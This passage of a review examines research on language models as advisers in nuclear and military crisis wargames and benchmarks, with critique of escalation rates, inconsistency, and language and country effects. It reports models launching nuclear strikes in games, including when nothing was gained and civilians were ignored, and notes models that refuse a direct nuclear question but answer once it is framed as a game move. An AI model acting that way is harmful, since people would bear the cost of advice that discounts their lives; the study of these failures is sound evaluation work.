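A rate per action can make a model look much safer than a rate per game, such as Payne's 95 per cent for tactical nuclear use. Nuclear strikes made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, but each run contained hundreds of actions, so this comes to 1.2 strikes per run. If strikes were independent of each other, about 70 per cent of runs would include at least one. The real share was probably lower, since one strike makes others in the same run more likely.

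The neutral starting scenario also had tensions built into it. According to the briefing, a nation called Orange wanted to regain its historic borders by any available means, including force, and a superpower called Red did not accept the independence of its neighbour Pink.

### Experts and simulated teams

Rivera's simulation had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have behaved better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model simulated whole teams of six, including their discussions.

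In the game, an American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The president wanted the teams to protect American lives first, protect the ships second and avoid escalation third. Each team recommended a response. In the second move, a new AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the teams had to respond again. Jensen and colleagues note that the game had no nuclear options.

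Across 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 did not differ statistically significantly from the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. This is weak evidence of agreement, because 48 teams are too few to reveal moderate differences. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets.

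The next table comes closest to measuring the ability to step back. It gives the chance of aggressive action in the second move.

| Players | After aggression in the first move | After de-escalation in the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Expert teams that began with restraint still usually turned aggressive, and the difference between the experts and GPT-4 could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o do seem to have been quicker to abandon restraint. But the weapon misfired whatever a team had recommended, so the game gave players little reason to stay restrained and couldn't teach them to find a way out of the crisis.

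Simulated players differed from human players most clearly in their discussions. They made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the team's choices. Groups of real advisers sometimes avoid mistakes because one of them objects, so a simulated committee without objections lacks much of what makes a committee useful.

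### Newer models

Later models have escalated too. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. An index of the civilian harm the models were willing to cause rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

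*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with students at American universities. The four simulations covered the Middle East, the Arctic, the rivalry between the United States and China over Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, players made one economic, one security and one political choice for each country or organisation, from menus of three to six options.

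In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what would result from choosing at random among three to six options (17 to 33 per cent).

Solopova and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing complexity of the scenarios, but there are simpler explanations in how they ran the study. The students saw the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the models wrote both rounds in one answer. The wildfire scenario, where agreement was highest, also had no second round. Nobody knows how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so we can't tell whether 54 per cent is high or low.

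The models' choices became significantly more severe in the second round, and the students' choices generally became more severe too. Each model chose for every country in advance, so it could not have been reacting to an opponent's provocation. It may have predicted that crises would get worse, or the second menu may have contained harsher options.

The models' justifications used cooperative language. The most common theme, "strategic stability and de-escalation", accounted for 34 to 38 per cent of main justifications. That category includes deterrence, however, so it could cover a justification for a show of force. An adviser that explains a harsh measure as a contribution to stability may be more persuasive than one that sounds aggressive, and an official who read only the explanation would miss the escalation.

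*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) found more restraint. Eight newer models played out a dispute over Greenland between the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight non-nuclear actions, ranging from a bilateral offer or a concession to economic pressure and military posturing. With no special framing, 87 per cent of choices in the English games were cooperative. All eight models escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts about international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation back almost to the starting level.

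The 87 per cent appears to be an average over all six roles. If so, it could hide large differences between them. Five players who always cooperated and a United States that escalated in 78 per cent of its moves would produce the same figure. A more basic problem is that the archive mixes real games with output from a mock program that stood in for the models. None of the Danish or Chinese games is confirmed as real. Of the 2,572 English games, 317 are mock and 70 are uncertain, and judging by its number of observations, the main analysis includes both groups.

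History gives a rough check on the results. The United States secretly offered Denmark $100 million in gold for Greenland in 1946. Denmark refused, but a 1951 defence agreement gave the United States extensive military access without ownership. In the simulation, the United States peacefully acquired the island in 1.9 per cent of the games that Adl and Williams counted as clean. That low rate fits Denmark's refusal to sell, but given the 1951 agreement, it may be more useful to know how often the models found an arrangement that gave the United States most of what it wanted without changing who held sovereignty.

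### Three games about a border

After reading the work of Rivera and Payne, League and Dawson expected their own games to escalate. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a military crisis over a long-disputed border. In the first version, the two sides avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players ended the crisis without even a demonstration. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

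League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, rather than the models' dispositions, cause escalation. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that these runs can't establish the cause. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players in the first two versions had no assigned goals, and players in all versions could propose any move instead of choosing from a menu.

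### What might cause escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training text as a reason models escalate. The classic works of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to accept a defeat, or how to end a nuclear war after the first few strikes. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private discussions that the training data doesn't include. A model that learned from this record would have seen far more examples of making threats than of backing down.

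This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) provides the best evidence against it. The study reran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and found an average escalation score of 6.37. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. When Elbaum and Panter instead asked the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted, the score fell by 57 per cent. That request contained no strategies, so the model must have already learned some from its training text. It could look for ways to de-escalate, but had only a weak tendency to do so without being asked.

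A low score doesn't necessarily mean good advice, though. As Elbaum and Panter admit, the simulation doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its objectives, so a government that surrendered on the first day could get a very low score. To test the training-text explanation directly, researchers could take two copies of a small model, train one further on histories of armistices and failed wars and the other on the same amount of deterrence theory, and run both through the same crises.

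Elbaum and Panter also found that some escalation happens by chance. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, from 1 to nearly 0 cut the score by 48 per cent. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of ordering a strike each time it chooses an action. If it plays eight nations, each choosing once a day for 14 days, it makes 112 choices, so the chance of at least one strike is 1 − 0.99^112, or about 68 per cent. At a temperature near zero, the model would nearly always take its most likely action, and the strikes would almost disappear. A real adviser's office could get a similar benefit by asking the model the same question many times and discarding the rare answers.

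Two other studies add to the evidence from League and Dawson's third game that goals cause escalation. When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. In Lamparth's wargame, adding the president's three priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. But in Rivera and colleagues' study, removing the goals did not significantly change any model's average escalation score, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no clear change in severe actions.

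The wording of a goal probably matters as much as its presence. Telling Red to settle the dispute "on its terms" nearly rules out compromise, so a model that fights may just be following instructions. Following them that literally is still a serious fault in an adviser. Kennedy's goal in October 1962 was to get the missiles out of Cuba, and he achieved it by giving something up.

Menus could encourage escalation by listing a nuclear strike that a player would not otherwise have considered. The wording of the options may matter too. In Rivera's list, a full nuclear attack "can lead to territorial expansion" as well as cause catastrophic damage, with no mention of retaliation. The description of peace negotiations includes a warning that the other side may ignore them. However, the Greenland players also chose from a menu and mostly cooperated. Payne's menu contained eight concessions that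 no model ever chose, so listing ways to de-escalate is evidently not enough to make models use them.

Deadlines may cause some of the escalation because a strike on the last turn brings no retaliation, as in Chupilkin's games with a known end. GPT-5.2 became far more violent in Payne's games with deadlines, though those scenarios differed in other ways. Deadlines can't explain all the escalation, since Rivera's models escalated from the first day.

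Training on human feedback might make a model more or less likely to escalate. GPT-4-Base, which lacked this training, chose nuclear strikes in 7.1 per cent of its actions, far more than the other models. This may not be strong evidence that feedback makes models safer, because picking at random from the 27 available actions, 2 of which were nuclear strikes, would give 7.4 per cent. GPT-4-Base may have been choosing almost at random rather than favouring nuclear strikes, although it sent too many messages for its choices to have been entirely random. Mistral-7B had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training, and it used nuclear weapons in about 0.25 per cent of its actions, much like GPT-3.5. Learning to follow instructions may therefore account for much of the difference.

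Like Payne, Panda and Reddie find it plausible that feedback training can itself cause escalation. GPT-5.2 was restrained for a long time and then suddenly violent, which would fit a version of this idea in which training makes a model mild in ordinary exchanges but doesn't teach it how to lose. Developers could test this by running the same model through the same crises before and after feedback training, but outsiders rarely have access to both versions.

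Perhaps language models escalate because they do not grasp what is at stake. Lamparth and colleagues cite John Emery's work on early American attempts to replace wargame players with computers, which led to more nuclear use. Researchers usually gave a similar explanation for this, that the programs had no moral values or empathy. Those programs did not learn from strategists' books as language models do, so training text can't have caused their escalation.

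The evidence from language models is mixed. Rivera told the models that their actions would have real consequences. In one variation, the researchers added that everything was a simulation with no effect on human lives. A model that was holding back to save lives should then have attacked more often, but none clearly did, and GPT-3.5 may have attacked less. This suggests that concern for lives did little to restrain the models. Yet *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but do answer when the same decision is a move in an academic game. Those models do treat nuclear war as a special subject, at least when the question looks real.

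A better test would change only the expected deaths in a crisis, from a thousand to a hundred million. A model that weighs outcomes should become much more reluctant to strike. If its choices barely changed, its fluent writing about the horror of nuclear war would be little evidence that it weighs outcomes.

### Separating goals from menus

League and Dawson's study differs from Payne's in two ways, its use of goals and its use of menus of actions. In principle, an experimenter could easily separate their effects by running the same crisis in four versions, with or without an assigned goal and with a menu or free choice. Existing studies give a hint of what happens in each version.

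| | Menu of actions | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal assigned | Payne: tactical nuclear use in nearly every game | League and Dawson, third game: nuclear use |
| No goal assigned | Rivera and colleagues, no-goals variation: fewer severe actions by GPT-3.5 | League and Dawson, first two games: no war |

The table suggests that goals explain why the models escalated in some games and not in others. But the games also differed in model, scenario and length, and any of these could have produced the pattern.

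A proper experiment would hold those things constant by using one version of one model, the same briefing and number of turns, and an opponent that follows a fixed script, so that one early accident does not change every later turn. The goal should leave room for a bargain, for example "keep the border towns under your control". Judges have to classify free-form moves, and they might count a vague threat as nuclear in one game and not in another. The experimenter should rewrite the menu choices as ordinary prose and give both kinds of move to judges who don't know which version they came from. It would also help to record the first serious offer of a settlement, since a game can end without nuclear use because it ran out of turns.

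Suppose that players use nuclear weapons in 20 per cent of games when they have no goal and choose their actions freely, 30 per cent when they have only a menu of actions that includes nuclear strikes, 70 per cent when they have only a goal, and 80 per cent when they have both. The goal adds 50 percentage points and the menu adds 10, so the goal is the main cause. If the figures are instead 20, 30, 25 and 90 per cent, the goal and the menu each have little effect alone, and the danger comes from combining them. Studies that varied only one of the two would miss this interaction.

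A few runs aren't enough to distinguish these patterns. A model that uses nuclear weapons in half of its games has a one-in-eight chance of avoiding them in three games in a row. Suppose a model uses them in all three games with a goal and in none of the three without one. Even if the goal had no effect, when three of six games turn nuclear, all three would fall in the same group one time in ten.

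Reliably distinguishing a 30 per cent rate from a 60 per cent rate takes about 40 games in each condition. Testing whether the goal's effect is 30 percentage points larger with a menu than without one takes about 80 games in each of the four versions, or 320 per model. Running that many games is inexpensive with language models, though it would be nearly impossible with generals. If all the games were about one border dispute, they would provide evidence only about that dispute, so the experimenter would have to repeat the exercise with other crises and other models.

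### Data about models or data about people

Panda and Reddie doubt that such games can teach much about human crises, however many times they are run. They think it is a category error to treat games among language models as wargames, because these games provide data about the models, while wargames are a way to study human judgement under pressure. Human players bring professional habits, private beliefs and attitudes to risk shaped by their careers, and much of a wargame's value comes from asking them afterwards why they acted as they did. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to support human players and organisers than to replace them.

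Critics are right that Rivera's results are commonly misused as evidence that eight real governments would drift into war within a fortnight. Payne agrees that his own games reveal more about machine psychology than about human failings.

The objection is much weaker when a government is deciding whether to trust a model as an adviser, because data about models are then what it needs. League and Dawson add that AI systems will probably inform national security decisions at every level. If so, a wargame without AI systems would misrepresent how a government decides, just as a game without an intelligence service would.

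Human wargames are also an imperfect guide to how people behave in real crises. League and Dawson point out that players' backgrounds and moods vary, and that games push people towards action in a way real life does not. Panda and Reddie themselves suspect that wargames overstate the willingness to use nuclear weapons. Neither the students in Solopova's simulations nor the experts in Lamparth's had to live with the consequences of their choices.

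Researchers can measure how far results from models apply to people by giving both the same game. Lamparth and colleagues did this for one crisis without nuclear weapons and found that how closely the models matched people varied from action to action. League and Dawson's border dispute is the obvious game to try next. If experienced officers also used nuclear weapons once told to settle the dispute on their own terms, the fault would lie largely in the instructions, and a government could fix it by writing better ones. If the officers looked for a deal and the models did not, better instructions might still help, but the models would lack something the officers had.

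## How far a model's answers change with the wording, language and country

Clearer instructions help a government only if the model's advice doesn't also depend on details that nobody meant as instructions. A consistent adviser gives the same advice whenever the relevant facts are the same, even if someone repeats or rewords the question or reorders the options. If any of these changes the recommendation from a blockade to an air strike, an official has little reason to trust either answer.

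A model's advice should sometimes change with the country. Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early in a war to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised never to use them first. If a model advises Pakistan but not China to make a nuclear threat in the same situation, the difference may simply reflect their doctrines. Someone therefore has to judge which changes in a model's answers were justified, which is harder than counting them.

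### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, designed their benchmark to vary these things separately. Two international security specialists wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate, on a five-rung ladder from no escalation to nuclear use. Three other subjects have 25 scenarios each: whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement, how strongly to intervene against another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

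The researchers varied the states in each scenario and added sentences that raise the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, giving about 380,000 answers. In one escalation prompt, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. Gemini rejected a nuclear first strike as disproportionate and recommended threatening nuclear use if the attacks continued.

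The table gives escalation results in per cent. The first column is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The last two columns are shares of prompts.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | All five answers identical | Nuclear in some runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9 | 0.98 | 31 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3 | 0.75 | 25 | 42 |
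| Qwen3 | 15.5 | 0.89 | 37 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1 | under 0.01 | 47 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 1.93 | 72 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 0 | 47 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7 | 0.74 | 36 | 20 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3 | 0.65 | 49 | 17 |

A model that picked at random would have chosen a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time, so all eight models avoided nuclear options to some extent. Most of their nuclear choices were threats, and each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

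Across all the models, the five answers were identical for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. Even a fairly consistent model could produce a figure this low. If it gave its most common answer 84 per cent of the time on every prompt, it would give that answer five times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement was between neighbouring options, such as threatening conventional force and using it. More worryingly, on 11 per cent of prompts the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear threat or nuclear use in another. For DeepSeek it was 23 per cent.

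The models' behaviour in a crisis does little to predict their behaviour elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models in escalation, but it declined to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven. Nearly every answer about building nuclear weapons was against it, but every prompt on that subject included an added sentence about officials' opinions, typically that some of them objected because the plan would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jensen and colleagues ran no version without such a sentence, so its influence is unknown and the answers may not reflect a firm principle.

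On the arms control questions, which had two options in shuffled order, Llama chose the second option 65 per cent of the time. It cooperated in 52 per cent of answers overall, which implies that it would have cooperated in roughly 68 per cent if the cooperative option had always come second, and 37 per cent if it had always come first. An evaluator who used one fixed order could have reported either figure as Llama's attitude to arms control.

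### What five runs can show

Suppose a model has a 15 per cent chance of picking a nuclear option on a particular prompt. The chance that it picks none in five runs is 0.85^5, or 44 per cent, so an evaluator who ran only that prompt five times would often conclude that the model never picks a nuclear option there. The evaluator would need 19 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Even with a true rate of 9.5 per cent, a model would have a one in twenty chance of picking no nuclear option in 30 runs.

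The benchmark addresses this by averaging over thousands of prompts. Each model gave nearly 30,000 answers about escalation, which is plenty for estimating its overall rate in these 76 scenarios, but five runs give little evidence of what it would do in any one of them.

An overall rate also doesn't show how nuclear answers are spread across prompts. If GPT-5.2 had a 15 per cent chance of picking a nuclear option on every prompt, about 56 per cent of prompts would have produced a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The actual figure was 21 per cent, so GPT-5.2 must pick nuclear options often on some prompts and hardly ever on most others. DeepSeek was less consistent on the same prompt, with 78 per cent of its nuclear answers coming from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. An official using GPT-5.2 would mainly need to know which situations lead it to recommend nuclear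 options. With DeepSeek, the official would also need to ask each question several times.

### Different advice for different states

The average nuclear-option rate depended heavily on which state the model was advising. It was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 for Pakistan, 17 for Russia and France, 14 for Britain, 12 for China, 11 for India and Israel, and just under 10 for the United States. GLM's rate rose from 13 per cent for the United States to 55 for North Korea. Claude's rose only from 8 to 14, and it was highest for Pakistan.

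Doctrine explains part of this pattern. China and India, which both have a policy of no first use, have low rates, while Pakistan's is high. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers that advised China mentioned its policy even though the prompt did not. But the United States, which has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, has the lowest rate. The models may treat its strong conventional forces as giving it better options, or they may have learned a portrayal of the United States as responsible and North Korea as reckless. Jensen and colleagues note that their design can't distinguish appropriate differences from bias.

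It is also unclear whether the models were advising North Korea or predicting its behavior. The question in the prompt is how North Korea should proceed, but a model could easily describe how it would proceed, as if playing an opponent in a wargame. To separate these explanations, evaluators could describe a state's forces and doctrine without naming it, record the model's advice, and then repeat the test with the name added. Any change in the advice would be due to the name.

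An earlier benchmark from the same group found almost the opposite pattern. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers filled in different countries to produce 66,473 questions. In a typical scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model were significantly more escalatory than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

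In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations, and Russia received more than Britain. The two tests used different models, and a model could consistently treat the United States as a country that intervenes often but doesn't need nuclear threats. Even so, the results make it hard to claim a general bias for or against a country, so an evaluator has to specify what kind of decision the bias affects.

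### Added pressure and missing options

Jensen and colleagues posed each escalation prompt in three versions. One was the prompt with no extra sentences. The other two added that analysts saw a threat to the state's survival, then raised either a strategic or a tactical nuclear strike as a possible response. The strategic version increased the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The tactical version had a significant effect only on DeepSeek, whose rate rose by 5.4 points.

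Whether a model should have changed its answer depends on which added sentence prompted the change. A threat to national survival is relevant, if the analysts are right, but some officials' support for a strike is not evidence that striking is wise. The researchers always added the two sentences together, so the results don't show which one changed the answers. Gemini's rate stayed at 13.2 per cent in all three versions, but this isn't clearly a strength, since it may have overlooked something important.

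The researchers also checked whether the fixed options left out recommendations the models would have preferred. They added "None of the above" to one prompt from each of 17 scenarios and gave these prompts to all eight models. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. In 28 of these 40 cases, at least one of two coders thought the model's own proposal came closest to the option it had usually picked before. Only one proposal had a nuclear element.

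Jensen and colleagues take this as support for their options, which seems fair for escalation but less so for arms control. On arms control, the models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions. GLM declined to cooperate in 72 per cent of its answers in the main test, but it might have chosen conditional cooperation in some of those cases if that had been an option.

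The paper lists other limits. All the prompts are in English, two people wrote all the scenarios, and the model must answer each question with one choice, without consulting allies or asking for more information. No human experts have answered the same questions, and there are no correct answers to grade against. Scale AI therefore warns against reading the results as a ranking of models' fitness to support nuclear decisions.

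### Answers in the model's own words

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) reused Lamparth's wargame about a clash near Taiwan but let five models write their own recommendations, as real advisers do, instead of choosing from a list. For each test, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 possible pairs.

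Their inconsistency score uses a program that matches words by their meaning in context. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated texts score about 1. To interpret the scores in between, the researchers altered some ordinary texts and scored the results. Swapping in synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping most of the words 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differed. All five models scored above 0.25, and GPT-4 was the least consistent.

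The score measures differences between texts, which may not be differences in policy. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, near the top of the scale. Both recommended going to the United Nations and talking directly to the other side. But one would have withdrawn a damaged destroyer, while the other would have spent $200 million to speed up automated defences for the fleet and authorised sailors to use flares and sound cannons. These differences are real, but smaller than a reader would expect from such a high score. Conversely, adding the word "not" can reverse a recommendation while barely changing the text.

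Lowering the temperature made the answers more alike, but they still varied with the wording of the prompt. At a temperature of zero, where a model should give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt that kept its meaning. The answers were more inconsistent than the researchers would expect from answers with the same meaning. This inconsistency was about as large as that from repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0.2, except for GPT-4, where it was smaller. Rewording alone did not cause more inconsistency than random sampling at the usual temperature of 1, although the paper's summary says without this qualification that it can. Prompts that also changed the crisis, the countries and the model's role had a larger effect, but the advice might reasonably change with the circumstances.

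A low temperature can therefore give a government false confidence in a model's answers. An official who repeats a question gets the same answer every time, but two officials who describe the crisis in slightly different words may get different answers, and neither would discover this by asking again.

### The same decision in Japanese

The language of a prompt shouldn't affect whether an AI model recommends a nuclear attack. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent of the French research institute INRIA tested whether it does, using nine models and prompts in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advises Alpha, an invented country with nuclear weapons that is competing for a resource with Beta, which has none. It reads a fixed history of nine escalating rounds, in which Alpha has already armed its weapons, and then chooses a level of pressure from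 0 to 10 for the tenth and last round. Level 10 is a nuclear launch, which destroys Beta and wins the game. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

Touchent ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times. Alpha was losing badly in one scenario, level with Beta in another, and certain to win anyway in the third. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a launch, in English and then in Japanese.

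| Model | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90, 43 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97, 90 | 93, 17 | 40, 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10, 0 | 33, 0 | 7, 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 53, 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100, 100 | 100, 93 | 100, 97 |

The other four models launched in at least 79 per cent of runs in both languages. With 30 runs per cell, small differences could easily be due to chance, and an observed rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of several per cent. Sonnet's fall from 93 to 17 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

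Changing the language made models more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others. In the winning scenario, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent to zero in French, while Gemini Pro's rose from 53 per cent to 100 in both French and Portuguese. When the two sides were level, Opus's rate rose from zero to 30 per cent in Portuguese. Two allied governments that asked the same model about the same crisis in different languages could therefore receive opposite advice.

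Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons centres on their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on it. In the winning scenario, Sonnet used moral vocabulary in 80 per cent of its Japanese answers and 43 per cent of its English ones. Among the English answers, it launched in 1 of the 13 that contained such words and 11 of the 17 that did not. These results fit the explanation, although no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Touchent also drew up the word list after reading the answers, and an answer may contain moral reasons even when something else led the model not to launch.

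A further experiment varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. Sonnet received the winning scenario and was told to write all its analysis in one language. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt, and poor translation can't explain the difference between 93 and 37 per cent because both results came from the English prompt.

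In the same experiment, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs when it was not told which language to reason in. Adding an instruction to reason in English, the language of the prompt, raised that to 93 per cent. The instruction was unrelated to the crisis, but it changed the launch rate more than switching the whole prompt to Japanese had.

### Why GPT-5.2 launches in one test and not the other

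GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs in every scenario and language that Touchent tried. It chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers in the nuclear benchmark. The two tests differ in nearly everything that should affect the decision.

| | Touchent's game | Nuclear benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Impossible | Possible in some scenarios, such as the one with China |
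| Aim | Win, and launching wins at once | No definition of winning |
| Countries | Invented | Real |
| Timing | Last round, weapons already armed | One decision in a continuing crisis |
| Nuclear threat | No separate option beyond arming, which Alpha has already done | One of the five options |

A model that only followed the stated aim would launch in Touchent's game, because launching guarantees victory and the rules attach no penalty to it. In the benchmark, the same model could expect a nuclear strike to end in disaster, and it could choose a threat instead, as GPT-5.2 did in 15 per cent of its answers. Touchent also ran GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither is a general measure of GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

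The winning scenario is still informative because Alpha was about to win by conventional means, so destroying Beta gained it almost nothing. Opus never launched there, while GPT-5.2 nearly always did, so GPT-5.2 evidently gave the people of Beta little or no weight when the prompt didn't mention them. That may be harmless in a board game, but it would be a serious fault in an adviser if an official described a real crisis in the same bare terms. Researchers could test this by changing one row of the table at a time, starting with retaliation.

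### Who supports the proposal

A model's rating of a proposal may also depend on who supports it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to score two dull but plausible policies from 0 to 100, a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The text was the same each time except for the foreign supporter, which was the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. Some prompts asked only for a number, and others also asked for a short justification. The table gives scores averaged across the two policies. Scores with EU support were within four points of those with American support.

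| Model | US, number only | China | Russia | US, with reasons | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Some of this may be sensible, since a country might well hesitate to report its cyberattacks to a system that Russia supports, and most of Claude's penalty came from that policy. But the models lowered their scores although no one had asked them to consider who supported a policy, and an official who saw only the score would not know why it was low. In a nuclear crisis, nearly every proposal to end it comes from the adversary or has its support. An adviser that took off 20 points for the adversary's support would have marked down Khrushchev's private letter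 before considering its terms.

Asking the models for reasons changed their judgements, which matters because officials often ask for reasons in order to check a judgement. DeepSeek hardly distinguished between the supporters until it was asked for reasons, when it deducted 33 points for Russia. Gemini became more lenient towards both China and Russia. The exact figures are rough because each combination was run only ten times, but an evaluator would need to test a model both with and without a request for reasons.

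Most studies of country bias have no neutral standard to measure it against. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, propose using each country's record in the UN Security Council, and define bias as the gap between that record and a model's picture of the country. In one test, four fairly small models voted as each permanent member on 66 failed draft resolutions. A model scored +1 if it voted in favour where the country had voted against, −1 for the reverse, and half a point for errors involving abstentions.

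All four models overstated how supportive the United States, Britain and France had been, with totals between 13 and 25. The totals for the United States ranged from 16 to 24.5, so an analyst who relied on these models would often have expected it to support drafts that it opposed. GPT-4o mini understated support from China and Russia, with a total of −30 for each. The other models were much closer to the record for those two countries and mostly overstated their support.

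Another test by Choi and colleagues is less convincing. They took Security Council resolutions that had passed, told the models that one permanent member had vetoed them, and asked which member it was. Mistral's model named Russia nearly nine times in ten. The researchers count this as bias because nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But the question forces the model to name a country, and Russia is a reasonable guess because it has used its veto so often. Using knowledge of Russia's record shouldn't count as bias under the researchers' own definition.

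### Consistent mistakes

Gemini was the most consistent model in the nuclear benchmark, giving five identical answers on 72 per cent of escalation prompts. An official who chose it for that reason would also be choosing the model that recommended nuclear use most often.

Suppose one model gives good advice 80 per cent of the time on every question, with its errors scattered at random. An official who asks it a question five times and takes the majority answer will get good advice 94 per cent of the time. A second model always gives the same answer to the same question, and its advice is good on 80 per cent of questions. Asking it five times does not improve that figure. On the questions it gets wrong, the official sees five identical recommendations and will probably trust them more than the first model's divided answers, although the divided answers are more useful.

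Taking the majority answer helps only if the model is right more often than not on that question. If it gives good advice 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five answers will be good only 32 per cent of the time. Discarding its rare answers would then throw away some of its best ones. In September 1962, John McCone, the director of the CIA, was nearly alone among American officials in expecting Soviet missiles in Cuba.

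## Judging whether an attack warning is real

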